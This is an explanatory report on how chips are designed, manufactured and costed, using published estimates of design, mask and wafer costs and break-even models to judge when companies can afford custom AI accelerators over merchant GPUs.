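# Cheaper chip design and fabrication and the rise of custom accelerators

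## How a chip is designed, made and paid for

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors (electrical switches) and the metal wires that join them into circuits. A laptop's main processor is a general-purpose chip, which can run any program. An accelerator runs one class of computation faster or with less energy than a general-purpose chip. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on accelerators because training a model and running it to produce answers (inference) both consist largely of multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers. Many AI developers use accelerators descended from graphics chips, called merchant GPUs, which Nvidia and AMD sell to any buyer. A few large companies also design or commission custom accelerators for their own use, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

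The main obstacle to building more custom accelerators is the cost of design, which people in the industry commonly put at hundreds of millions of dollars for the newest manufacturing processes. Better design software, factory runs shared by many customers, and openly published designs could all lower that cost. How much they could lower it depends on which parts of the work take the most money and time.

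### From specification to finished chip

The company that designs a chip often hands the design to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other firms. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Other companies, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell the electronic design automation (EDA) software that turns a description of a circuit into a layout a factory can make. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the whole job into thirteen stages, many of which overlap.

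A company that wants a neural network accelerator first specifies what the chip must compute, how fast, with how much power and silicon, and by what date. It also chooses a node, or generation of manufacturing process. Nodes are named in nanometres, such as 28 nm or 3 nm, and smaller numbers mean denser transistors. Architects then divide the chip into blocks, decide how much memory to put beside the arithmetic units and how wide to make the connections, and simulate different versions. They produce a block diagram with an area budget for each block.

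Design engineers turn that diagram into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a circuit does on each tick of its clock. The code specifies which numbers leave which small stores, what arithmetic is done on them, and where the results go. RTL looks like a computer program, but the circuits it describes all operate at the same time. The slowest path between two stores limits the clock speed, so if that path takes 0.2 nanoseconds, the clock can't run faster than 5 GHz.

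Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 per cent of the RTL in most large chips is custom work. The rest consists of IP (intellectual property) blocks, which are ready-made, tested parts that the company licenses or reuses from its earlier chips. Arm licenses processor cores, and Synopsys licenses the controllers that connect a chip to memory and other devices. A company that wanted its own controller for PCIe, a standard link between a processor and its peripherals, would need a dedicated team to design it and prove that it complies with the standard, when it could license one for a fraction of the cost. In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020) estimate that an accelerator's specialised block has hundreds to thousands of times fewer lines of code than the system of memory, wiring and control around it.

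Verification engineers then check that the RTL meets the specification, which can take up to 70 per cent of a project's effort. They run the code in a simulator, feed it millions of random legal inputs, and compare the results with those of a reference model. For critical control logic they use formal tools, which either prove that a property holds for every possible input or produce a counterexample, but these tools run out of capacity on wide arithmetic circuits. Simulation is slow, so teams also load the design into large arrays of FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The design runs there at about 50 MHz, a thousand times faster than in simulation, so the software team can boot an operating system on it before the chip is made. Once the tests cover every listed case and no serious bug remains open, the company freezes the RTL.

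Physical design turns the frozen RTL into a chip layout. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a list of logic gates and their connections, using a catalogue of ready-drawn gates. Other programs place the gates on the silicon, route the wires and build the network that carries the clock signal. Engineers repeat these steps many times until the layout meets its targets for speed, power and area. All these steps depend on the process design kit (PDK), the files and rules needed to lay out a chip for a given node. Foundries release PDKs under confidentiality agreements. According to Wong and colleagues, the largest customers get access three or more years before production, ordinary customers get it later, and universities often receive only part of a kit, many years after the process has matured. Finally, sign-off programs check the layout against the foundry's rules (the manual for an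 advanced node is over a thousand pages long), confirm that the drawn wires match the intended circuit, and test whether signals still arrive on time in chips manufactured slightly slow.

Tape-out is when the company hands the finished layout file to the foundry. That file is used to make a mask set, the stencils that print the design layer by layer onto a wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made. Every new design needs its own mask set. The wafer goes through thousands of processing steps, and the factory then cuts it into dies, each a copy of the chip. First samples usually arrive eight to twelve weeks after tape-out.

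A bare die is fragile and its contacts are tiny, so the foundry or a packaging company mounts it in a package. This step has become demanding for AI accelerators. A lithography machine cannot print a die larger than 26 by 33 millimetres, so designers who want more silicon combine several smaller dies, or chiplets. They also mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. The industry calls this advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Test machines then apply thousands of stored patterns to every chip. Some chips also spend 72 to 168 hours at high temperature, so that weak ones fail before they reach customers. If one of a chip's many cores is defective, the manufacturer can disable it and sell the chip as a cheaper model.

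Designers often find bugs in the first samples that verification missed, so the first version rarely goes into production. Sometimes a workaround in the chip's firmware is enough. If the fault lies only in the wiring, the company can replace the masks for a few metal layers, and designers leave spare gates on the die for this purpose. A deeper fault requires a full respin, in which the engineers correct the design, repeat verification and physical design, usually pay for a new mask set, and wait for the factory to make new chips. This takes months, while competitors' chips go on sale. A design tool that produces RTL faster but lets more bugs through may therefore save no time or money.

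### One-time cost and unit cost

A company pays for the work from specification to mask set once per design, whether it makes a thousand chips or ten million. This non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost covers the engineers' pay, licences for software and IP blocks, the computers that run the simulations, the masks and any respins.

Unit cost is what each further copy costs to make, package and test. Part of it is a share of the wafer, and since some dies on every wafer fail, the good ones have to cover the bad. If a wafer carries 60 dies and 45 work, each working die bears a forty-fifth of the wafer's price. HBM and packaging come on top. The two kinds of cost combine as follows:

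cost per chip = unit cost + one-time cost / number of chips made

If a design's one-time cost is 100,000 times the cost of making one chip, the total cost per chip is eleven times the manufacturing cost when the company makes 10,000 chips, twice that cost at 100,000, and 1.1 times at a million. Halving the one-time cost would cut the total cost per chip by nearly half at 10,000 chips, but by less than 5 per cent at a million. The same arithmetic explains the trade in IP blocks, since a vendor that designs a memory controller once can spread the cost over many customers' chips.

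### From general-purpose processor to fixed-function chip

How many copies of a chip a company can use or sell depends partly on how many jobs the chip can do. A general-purpose processor, or CPU, works through a list of simple instructions and can run any program. A GPU applies each instruction to many numbers at once. It is also programmable, but only work that splits into many similar pieces runs well on it. An FPGA holds a circuit for one job, and engineers can load a different circuit without paying for new masks, but it is 10 to 100 times less efficient than fixed circuitry, according to *Domain Specific Accelerators*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati. The least flexible is the fixed-function chip, an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) whose one job cannot be changed after manufacture.

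The slides compare a CPU, a GPU, an FPGA and a fixed-function chip on one task, aligning two gene sequences. Programmers wrote the GPU version in one day, and it was 25 times as efficient as the CPU. The FPGA version took two months of RTL design and tuning and was four times as efficient as the GPU. The fixed-function chip was 16 times as efficient as the FPGA, and so 1,600 times as efficient as the CPU, but it had a large one-time cost and no flexibility.

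TPUs and most other AI accelerators are less flexible than GPUs but more flexible than fixed-function chips. They run many different neural networks and little else. Dally, Turakhia and Han favour this middle ground. A chip for one application may never be made in large enough numbers to repay its design cost, and a new algorithm can make it obsolete. Designing for a whole field of applications gives the chip more uses and keeps most of the efficiency.

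### Why a specialised circuit uses less energy

Each new node fits more transistors into the same area, but supply voltages have almost stopped falling, so a chip that switched all its transistors at once would exceed its power budget. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz addressed this problem in a 2014 conference keynote, *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, and argued that further gains would require specialised computing engines.

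Horowitz's best-known figures are for a single addition instruction, which takes a general-purpose processor about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching the instruction from the on-chip instruction cache takes 25, access to the registers, the small stores that hold the numbers, takes 6, and control takes nearly all the rest. The addition itself takes less than one picojoule, and a circuit that only adds can avoid most of the other 69. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, calls this breakdown the first key insight behind Google's TPU, and gives the energy of an 8-bit addition at 45 nm as 0.03 picojoules.

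Measurements on other processors also show that computation takes a small share of the energy, though the share varies a great deal with the instruction. In *Snitch*, Zaruba (2020) found that one step of a loop that multiplies and sums numbers took 317 picojoules on a processor able to run a full operating system, of which 28 went on the computation. *The Cost of Application-Class Processing* (2019) puts the share below 1 per cent for simple integer instructions on a core of the same design. Dally, Turakhia and Han cite a 28 nm Arm processor, which reorders its instructions to gain speed, that uses about 4,000 times as much energy on an instruction as the computation itself needs.

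Instructions are only part of the overhead. Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*, a paper that Horowitz co-wrote, give these figures for 16-bit numbers at 45 nm:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with one addition |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18 | 1× |
| Multiplication | 0.62 | 3.4× |
| Access to a 16-word register file | 0.12 | 0.7× |
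| Access to a 4,000-word on-chip memory | 8 | 44× |
| Access to a 32,000-word on-chip memory | 11 | 61× |
| Access to DRAM (main memory, on separate chips) | 640 | 3,556× |

Larger memories use more energy per access because the signals travel along longer wires. This limits the gains from specialisation. If memory takes half of the energy, eliminating the energy used by arithmetic and control would only double the system's efficiency. Pedram and colleagues calculate that on-chip memory has to serve more than 99 per cent of requests before DRAM stops dominating memory's energy use.

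An accelerator therefore needs to use each number many times once it has fetched it, and matrix multiplication allows this. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations on only 3n² numbers, but the naive method rereads one of the matrices from DRAM n times, making about n³ accesses. If the program works instead on tiles of b × b numbers that fit on the chip, the count falls to about 2n³/b + 2n², which is about 120 times fewer for n = 4,096 and b = 256. Programmers can use tiles on any processor. The first TPU also built the reuse into its wiring. In its grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, numbers pass from each unit to its neighbour on successive clock ticks, so one fetch serves more than a hundred operations. Jouppi reports that this cut the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. Han, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *EIE*, instead compressed a neural network until it fitted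 into on-chip memory, where reading it took 120 times less energy than fetching it from DRAM.

Some algorithms must be redesigned to gain much from a custom chip. When Dally, Turakhia and Han considered a chip for an existing gene-sequencing program, they found that memory bandwidth would limit the speedup to four or five times, even though the alignment circuit alone ran 150,000 times faster than a CPU. They achieved a speedup of more than 200 times only by redesigning the method to do far less of the memory-bound filtering and 560 times more alignment.

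The savings are also much smaller against a GPU than against a CPU, because a GPU can have specialised instructions of its own. One matrix instruction on Nvidia's V100 performs 128 arithmetic operations, so the energy used to fetch it is spread across all of them. Using Horowitz's data, Dally, Turakhia and Han estimate that arithmetic takes 77 per cent of that instruction's energy, and 87 per cent for a later version that works on 8-bit integers. A dedicated chip could therefore save at most 23 or 13 per cent of the energy used for the multiplication itself. Dally was Nvidia's chief scientist and had an interest in the answer, but the estimate covers only the multiplication, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that a dedicated chip may move data more efficiently and need not carry circuits for other jobs. Data movement is also the hardest part to compare fairly. *Hardware Acceleration for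 Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, notes that performance per watt, the useful computation a chip delivers for each watt it draws, depends on the number of requests the chip handles together, the length of the input, the number format, and whether the tester counts the power used by the memory, the network and the host computer.

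## Published estimates of what a new chip costs

The most widely quoted figures for the one-time cost of a chip come from International Business Strategies (IBS), a semiconductor consultancy. In 2018 IBS estimated that designing a 5 nm chip would cost $542.2 million, more than ten times its figure for 28 nm. According to *Big Trouble At 3nm*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, IBS estimated $500 million to $1.5 billion for a 3 nm chip, with a complex Nvidia GPU at the top of that range. IBS later estimated about $725 million for a fairly large 2 nm chip.

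At these costs, it seems only a few rich companies can afford to design chips for the newest nodes. In the ETNews article *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*, the Korean reporter Dongjoon Kwon listed only five companies able to design a 3 nm chip (Samsung, Qualcomm, Apple, Nvidia and AMD) and called the node "unthinkable" for start-ups.

### How IBS revised its figures

IBS has published several editions of its estimates, and the figure for a given node has usually fallen from one edition to the next. The table gives the estimates in millions of dollars.

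| Node | 2014 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | about 85 | 51 | – | about 40 |
| 16/14 nm | about 310 | about 106 | – | – |
| 7 nm | – | 298 | 222 | 217 |
| 5 nm | – | 542 | 436 | 416 |
| 3 nm | – | 500–1,500 | 650 | 590 |

The 2014 column comes from *What Will That Chip Cost?*, the main published critique of these estimates, and the 2020 column from *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*, both published by Semiconductor Engineering. The 2022 column comes from ETNews.

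The estimated cost of designing a 5 nm chip fell by 23 per cent in four years, and the 16/14 nm estimate fell by about two-thirds between 2014 and 2018. Either the early figures were too high, or chips became cheaper to design as each process matured. Semiconductor Engineering does not settle which, but there is good reason to expect some real decline. The first customers on a node have crude tools and hire more engineers to compensate. Later customers get automated tools and IP blocks that other companies have already tested.

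The timing of the revisions suggests that IBS was also correcting a forecast. It cut its 5 nm estimate by 20 per cent between 2018 and 2020, when foundries were only beginning to ramp up the process, but by only 5 per cent over the next two years, when designers should have been learning fastest. There are too few data points to be sure, and IBS may have changed its assumptions between editions. Either way, an estimate for the newest node is a poor guide to what later customers will pay. If the 2 nm estimate falls as the 5 nm estimate did, it will drop from $725 million to about $560 million.

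The critics have also been wrong, by cutting the estimates too far. Semiconductor Engineering applied a discount like that of 2014 to 2018 and arrived at about $280 million for 5 nm and $160 million for 7 nm, well below IBS's 2022 figures. VBsemi, a component seller, reposted a series that puts 5 nm at $449 million and 2 nm at $724 million. The 2 nm figure is so close to IBS's that the series may be a later IBS edition in which the 5 nm estimate went back up, but a repost is weak evidence.

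### What the $725 million includes

Software is the largest item in the 2 nm estimate. Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, gives about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, leaving about $257 million for everything else. Whether to count software depends on the company designing the chip. An accelerator needs a compiler and drivers, so a new entrant has to pay for them, while a company that already has them can reuse much of the code for its next chip. Without software, the estimate falls to about $411 million.

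Shilov points out that the IBS figure also assumes a company with no IP of its own that develops a large chip from scratch, without AI-enabled design tools. Start-ups usually design something smaller and license whatever they can, and established companies reuse their own blocks. According to Arm, one partner saved 80 engineering years on a high-end chip by starting from Arm's customisable design. Semiconductor Engineering argues that no chip has ever cost the published sums, because no company starts from scratch. ETNews treats the IBS figures as maximum costs.

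Isadore Katz of Siemens, which sells design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that a large company like Nvidia or Qualcomm develops one architecture for a new node and then derives a family of chips from it. Each chip in the family costs less than IBS's estimate, but the whole platform may cost more. Shilov says large companies tend to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, on a platform.

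Semiconductor Engineering also objects that if a 5 nm chip really cost $542 million, "only two or three chips" would be in production. High sales volumes weaken this objection, since $542 million spread over 100 million phone processors is only $5.42 each.

The number of 2 nm designs is evidence against the prediction that only a handful of firms would use the newest nodes. According to DIGITIMES's *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, TSMC's customers have taped out four times as many 2 nm designs as 3 nm designs at the same stage. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google and MediaTek among the companies that have booked 2 nm capacity, and none of the four was on the Korean list for 3 nm. All four are very large, so this is evidence that more large companies are buying, but not that entry is cheap.

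These objections are at least a decade old. Design & Reuse's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?*, a summary of a 2014 article, contrasted projections of up to $300 million for a leading-edge chip with real costs that were "generally much lower". But many of the people who raise these objections work for companies that sell design software or IP blocks, and those companies benefit when customers believe a chip is affordable. Even Semiconductor Engineering concedes that the published numbers are the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs.

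News reports have since disagreed about what the $725 million covers. In June 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times attributed the figure to supply-chain sources. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) repeated it as the cost of developing a single 2 nm chip. A day later TechNode described it as the cost of taking TSMC's 2 nm process from research to mass production, and Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* described it as the cost of building 2 nm factories. Only the single-chip reading is plausible, since IBS put the cost of developing a 3 nm process at $4 billion to $5 billion, and a factory costs far more than that.

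### Budgets of real chips

Few companies publish what a chip cost them, so the best evidence comes from what start-ups raise and what they tell analysts. *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, a 2022 article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the firm had worked with several start-ups that built chips on TSMC's 7 nm process for $50 million to $75 million each, including software, design and tape-out. That is between a quarter and a third of IBS's figure for the node. Part of the gap reflects the kind of chip start-ups choose to build, since many AI chips consist of one arithmetic unit copied many times, which is much simpler than fitting many different components onto one die.

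Nick Ilyadis of the chip company Achronix told Semiconductor Engineering that Innovium, a start-up founded in 2014, built its first chip with $150 million. Innovium raised $402 million in all and still had $145 million in cash when Marvell bought it in 2021. By then it had reached its third generation of chips, at 7 nm, so it had spent about $257 million of investors' money on three generations, plus whatever it earned from sales.

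Such budgets leave little room for mistakes. SemiAnalysis counted six revisions of Intel's Ice Lake server processor before it shipped. It counted twelve of the successor, Sapphire Rapids, by mid-2022, when Intel had still not cleared that chip for volume production. Intel sells enough processors to absorb the cost of the new masks, but the delays hurt it badly, and similar delays might put a start-up out of business.

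Published budgets for recent chips are even rarer. The closest figure for a large company's custom chip is a revenue forecast. Alchip, a Taiwanese firm that designs chips for other companies, expects a single new US project to bring in about $1 billion in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). Most of that sum probably pays for finished chips, so it reflects the size of the programme much more than the one-time cost.

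### One engineer and 1,024 cores

The Epiphany-V project cost far less than any of these budgets. The chip is a processor with 1,024 cores, 4.56 billion transistors and an area of 117 square millimetres, designed for TSMC's 16 nm process. Andreas Olofsson of the small US company Adapteva led the work on a fixed budget from DARPA, the US defence research agency. It began in September 2015 and reached tape-out the following summer. Olofsson's paper *Epiphany-V* (2016) lists 4,100 hours of his own work, 500 by a colleague who wrote the simulator and software kit, and 512 by three contractors, which total about two and a half years of work for one person.

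Olofsson blames much of the usual cost on waiting. A team of 100 US engineers costs over $50,000 a day even when it gets nothing done, and a delay in one part of a complex design holds up people working on other parts. His own project changed so often that he worked alone from January 2016 to finish it within budget.

The design suited a tiny team. Olofsson laid out a processor tile and repeated it across the chip, joining the tiles edge to edge so that he didn't have to wire the top level separately. Scripts turned the RTL into a finished layout in 18 to 30 hours on a single server bought in 2010. He could also draw on four earlier generations of the architecture and an existing compiler, although he rewrote 95 per cent of the RTL.

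Olofsson concluded that he had designed the chip at 1/100 of the normal cost, which is believable for labour but doubtful for the total. He gives no total in dollars, and the consensus he cites for a leading-edge design runs from $20 million to $1 billion, so a hundredth could be anywhere from $200,000 to $10 million. At his own rate for engineers, about $500 a day each, the 5,112 hours would cost roughly $320,000, well under a hundredth of the $106 million or so that IBS gave for a 16/14 nm chip in 2018. But a full mask set, which costs over $1 million even at the older 28 nm node, would have taken the total above that hundredth, and licences for design tools and IP blocks cost extra.

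Olofsson also wrote before the chips came back from the foundry, so he had no measurements of speed or power and could not know whether the design would need a respin. His result is good evidence that one experienced engineer can take a regular, repetitive design to tape-out at an advanced node, but much weaker evidence about the cost of a finished product, which has to work, run customers' software and come with support.

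### Masks, wafers and factories

Even if design were free, a company would still have to pay for masks and wafers. The prices below are outside estimates, not official ones.

| Node | Mask set | Wafer | New factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–45 nm | hundreds of thousands of dollars | – | – |
| 28 nm | over $1 million | – | – |
| 7 nm | over $10 million | – | – |
| 3 nm | approaching $40 million | about $20,000 | about $20 billion |
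| 2 nm | – | about $30,000 | about $28 billion |
| 1.4 nm | – | up to $45,000 | up to $49 billion initially |

The mask costs come from SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* reports IBS's wafer and factory figures for 3 nm and 2 nm, which assume a factory that starts about 50,000 wafers a month. An earlier projection put the 2 nm wafer at $25,000. The 1.4 nm wafer price comes from the Commercial Times report, and the 1.4 nm factory figure comes from Design & Reuse's *TSMC's first 1.4nm chip facility ahead of schedule* (2025).

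Masks make up only about 7 per cent of IBS's $590 million estimate for a 3 nm chip, but they take a larger share of a small project's budget. A start-up that builds a 7 nm chip for $50 million to $75 million spends at least 13 to 20 per cent of its budget on them. Better design tools would raise that share, because they reduce engineering costs but not the price of masks. Sharing a mask set on a multi-project wafer lowers it. ETNews puts the price of a place on such a wafer at the most advanced node at 2 billion to 4 billion won (roughly $1.6 million to $3.3 million), including IP.

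A more expensive wafer can still yield cheaper transistors, because each new node fits more of them into the same area. For many years the extra density more than made up for the higher wafer price, but analysts disagree about whether it still does. SemiAnalysis said in 2022 that cost per transistor was still falling at 5 nm and 3 nm for customers with large volumes. The firm's *TSMC 3nm fab costs* adds that most designs would gain only about 30 per cent in density at 3 nm, not the advertised 56 per cent. That would make each transistor more expensive unless companies adjusted their designs. Sims cites an analysis in which cost per transistor has not fallen for more than a decade.

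The outlook for cost per transistor is worse at 1.4 nm. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, promised a density gain of close to 20 per cent over 2 nm. If the wafer price rises by half, as the $45,000 figure implies, each transistor will cost about a quarter more. Customers would be paying for lower power use, which Wei promised would fall by 25 to 30 per cent at the same speed.

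Chip factories have become more expensive mainly because each node needs more equipment, and that equipment costs more. According to BCG's *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs*, the newest lithography machines are expected to cost about twice as much as the previous kind, which sold for over $150 million each. TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux* estimates that the cost of the research needed to create a process grows by close to 30 per cent per node and is heading for nearly $10 billion at the 0.7 nm node. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. It kept the annual budget unchanged in October, when it had nearly 25 construction projects under way, as 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*. Foundries recover these costs through wafer prices, so chip designers pay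 them as part of the unit cost, not the one-time cost.

Wafer prices are also rising at existing nodes. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reported that TSMC could not meet demand even with 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. In July 2026 TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* cited sources who expected rises of up to 10 per cent from the start of 2027. By November foundries were telling Taiwanese design firms to expect increases of 10 to more than 20 per cent, according to TechSpot, and the research firm TrendForce forecast the sharpest rises for the smaller, 8-inch wafers. Scarcity explains part of the rise. Wei described the gap between demand and supply as very big, and TSMC's gross margin had reached 67.7 per cent. He also told analysts that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices, because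 its customers had to survive. TSMC reportedly now sets each customer a credit limit and wants cash for any part of an order above it, which may make buying wafers harder for small customers.

The estimated cost of designing a chip at a given node has fallen, by about a quarter at 5 nm between 2018 and 2022 and by about half at 28 nm between 2014 and 2022. The price of a wafer at a given node, however, is now rising. At the frontier, the costs of design, masks, wafers, factories and process research have all risen from one node to the next.

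## Economic models of when a custom chip pays

A company that buys merchant GPUs pays nothing up front for their design. A company that builds its own chip spends a large sum first and then saves money on every copy, so it needs enough copies to earn the sum back. The number it needs is the break-even volume:

break-even volume = one-time cost / saving per chip

The saving per chip is what the company would have paid for merchant hardware to do the same work, minus the unit cost of its own chip.

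In an illustrative example with round numbers, a merchant GPU costs $25,000 and a custom chip that does the same work costs $7,000 per unit, a saving of $18,000 each. The custom chip also has a one-time cost of $300 million, including $40 million for masks, roughly the price of a 3 nm set.

| Design cost | Masks | One-time cost | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| $260 million | $40 million | $300 million | about 16,700 chips |
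| $26 million (ten times cheaper) | $40 million | $66 million | about 3,700 chips |
| nothing | $40 million | $40 million | about 2,200 chips |

Making design ten times cheaper cuts the break-even volume by more than three quarters. After that, masks account for 61 per cent of the one-time cost, so better design tools can't lower the break-even volume much further. A respin that needs a full new mask set adds 2,200 chips to the break-even volume.

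Cheaper design matters most to smaller buyers. A company that needs 10,000 chips would lose $120 million on the project at the original design cost but gain $114 million if design cost a tenth as much. A company that needs 100,000 chips would gain $1.5 billion at the original cost, and the same reduction would raise that gain by only 16 per cent.

The break-even volume depends as much on the saving per chip as on the one-time cost. If the custom chip does only half the work of the GPU, the company needs two, for a total of $14,000, to replace each GPU. The saving falls to $11,000 per GPU, and the company has to replace about 27,300 GPUs to break even. A full calculation would also include the electricity each option uses over its lifetime.

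### Moonwalk and the choice of node

Companies that run data centres usually reason from their total cost of ownership, which covers hardware, electricity, cooling and buildings. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) apply the two-for-two rule, which three of them had proposed in *ASIC Clouds* (2016). Under this rule, such a company should build a chip if it spends more than twice the chip's one-time cost on the computation and the chip would at least halve the cost of each unit of computing.

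Suppose a company would spend T on existing hardware, and a custom chip with a one-time cost of F would make the same computing cheaper by a factor of g. Building the chip saves money if F + T/g is less than T, so g must exceed T/(T − F). The break-even value of g is 2 when T is twice F, but only about 1.11 when T is ten times F.

*Chiplet Cloud* (2023), a proposal for chips that serve language models, shows how easily a large workload passes this test. It extends the Moonwalk cost model to 7 nm and estimates a one-time cost of about $35 million. It takes the cost of running ChatGPT on GPUs as $255 million a year and concludes that a custom chip need only be 1.14 times as cost-effective as GPUs to pay for itself (the formula above gives 1.16). This conclusion depends on the estimate of the one-time cost. With the $217 million that IBS estimated for a 7 nm chip in 2022, the chip would have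 to be 6.7 times as cost-effective to pay for itself within a year, or 1.4 times within three years.

Most accelerators in the research literature beat general-purpose hardware by far more than a factor of two, so Khazraee and colleagues concluded that one-time cost was the real obstacle. They looked for ways to trade some of that excess performance for a cheaper design, and the most effective was to use an older process node.

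To test this, they designed whole servers, including the chips, circuit boards, power supplies and cooling, for four jobs: mining two cryptocurrencies, converting video between formats, and running neural networks. They repeated the designs for chip manufacturing processes from 250 nm, which dates from the 1990s, to 16 nm. The neural network servers needed chips made at 40 nm or newer to respond quickly enough.

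| Neural network chip | One-time cost | Lifetime cost per trillion operations a second | Gain over the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $3.3 million | $100 | 175× |
| 28 nm | $4.3 million | $44 | 397× |
| 16 nm | $8.6 million | $18 | 989× |

The 40 nm chip already cuts the GPU bill by 99.4 per cent. Moving to 28 nm costs about $1 million more and saves a further 0.3 per cent of the original bill, so it pays only when that bill exceeds $326 million. By the same calculation, the threshold for 16 nm is about $2.9 billion. The geometric mean of the 16 nm thresholds across all four jobs was $6.36 billion. For Bitcoin mining, even a 250 nm chip was cheaper overall than GPUs once the GPU bill passed $610,000.

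After 90 nm, each new node gave less for the money, because supply voltages almost stopped falling while masks kept getting more expensive. A mask set cost $65,000 at 250 nm, $1.25 million at 40 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. Licensing one block that connects a chip to DRAM cost $280,000 at 40 nm and $750,000 at 16 nm, and the cost of physical design per gate doubled between 28 nm and 16 nm.

The case for old silicon is weaker for AI chips today. Khazraee and colleagues took their neural network chip's properties from an academic design and compared it with the Nvidia K20X, a 2012 GPU with no matrix instructions. By their figures, each operation costs 5.6 times as much at 40 nm as at 16 nm. A chip that gains a factor of 175 from specialisation is still worthwhile after that loss, but one that gains a factor of two or three is not. Current merchant GPUs have matrix circuits and use much newer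 nodes, so an old node suits jobs that GPUs do badly.

In the Moonwalk model, design tools can also save a smaller share of the one-time cost than in the IBS estimates. Masks make up two thirds of that cost for the 16 nm neural network chip, far more than in the IBS figures, so even free design would cut it by only a third. This is largely because the chip repeats one small accelerator across the die, and the company pays for the accelerator's physical design only once.

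Cost estimates for small, regular chips can easily omit design. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes a 28 nm chip with a small language model permanently built in. It puts the unit cost at $64 and adds about $2.5 million for masks, for a total of $314 per chip at 10,000 copies, $89 at 100,000 and $66 at a million. It leaves out the cost of engineers and licences. In the Moonwalk model, masks are only about half of the one-time cost of a 28 nm neural network chip, so the $314 figure is probably at least $180 too low.

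### Spreading one design over several products

A company can also lower its break-even volume by using one design in several products. If it makes each product as a single large die, it can reuse the RTL of individual blocks, but it has to repeat system verification and physical design and buy new masks every time. With chiplets, it can put the same finished die into each product.

Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, modelled the difference. They estimate the one-time cost of a die as follows:

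one-time cost = (chip-level cost per mm² × die area) + (design cost per mm² × area, summed over the blocks) + fixed cost

The chip-level cost covers system verification and physical design, and the fixed cost covers masks and IP licences. A company that makes single-die products pays the block costs once but the chip-level and fixed costs for every product. With chiplets, it pays all three once per chiplet. It also has to design a package for each product and an interface between the dies. Feng and Ma assume the interface takes up 10 per cent of the silicon.

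For a single product, chiplets usually raise the one-time cost, because each different chiplet needs its own masks. Smaller dies have better yield, since a defect ruins less silicon. Feng and Ma split an 800 mm² design at 5 nm into two chiplets and found that the savings from better yield covered the extra one-time cost only at about two million units.

Feng and Ma also modelled the reuse of one chiplet design across three 7 nm products, which contained one, two and four copies of it and had assumed sales of 500,000 each. For the largest product, the one-time cost of chip design was nearly three quarters lower than with a single die. Using one package for all three products saved design work on the largest but raised the total cost of the smallest by more than 20 per cent. In principle, six chiplet designs and a package with four positions could make well over a hundred products, though they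 acknowledge that few would have enough buyers.

A company that needs something no existing chiplet provides still has to pay for a new die. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) modelled a system of four chiplets, three of which were already in mass production. The new die was a quarter of the silicon, but at low volumes its one-time cost dominated the system's total cost. In the illustrative example above, a new die that needed a quarter of the design work and a full mask set would cost $105 million, so the break-even volume would fall from 16,700 to about 5,800. *CATCH* also allows several projects to share a mask set. If the company paid for only a quarter of the new die's masks, the break-even volume would be about 4,200.

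The best way to divide a chip also depends on how many copies the company will make. Zhang and Shen (2026), in *NOP GENERATOR*, wrote software that searches for the cheapest combination of chiplets, nodes and packaging at a given volume. They tested it on chips including the GA100, the processor in Nvidia's A100 accelerator, which has a single 7 nm die and six HBM stacks. They searched for the best design at each of three volumes and reported each design's one-time and recurring costs. The last three columns combine these into a cost per package.

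| Design optimised for | One-time cost | Recurring cost per package | Total at 10,000 | Total at 1 million | Total at 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | $51 million | $1,800 | $6,914 | $1,851 | $1,801 |
| 1 million units | $56 million | $1,735 | $7,380 | $1,792 | $1,736 |
| 100 million units | $174 million | $1,707 | $19,150 | $1,882 | $1,709 |

The design for 10,000 units combines many small 6 nm compute dies with many separate 28 nm cache dies. The design for 100 million puts the cache on the 6 nm die, which costs far more to develop but needs fewer vertical connections, so fewer packages fail during assembly. Under the break-even formula, the middle design becomes cheapest at about 82,000 units and the most integrated one at about 4.2 million. Halving all one-time costs would halve both thresholds, so cheaper design work would make more integrated chips worthwhile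 at lower volumes.

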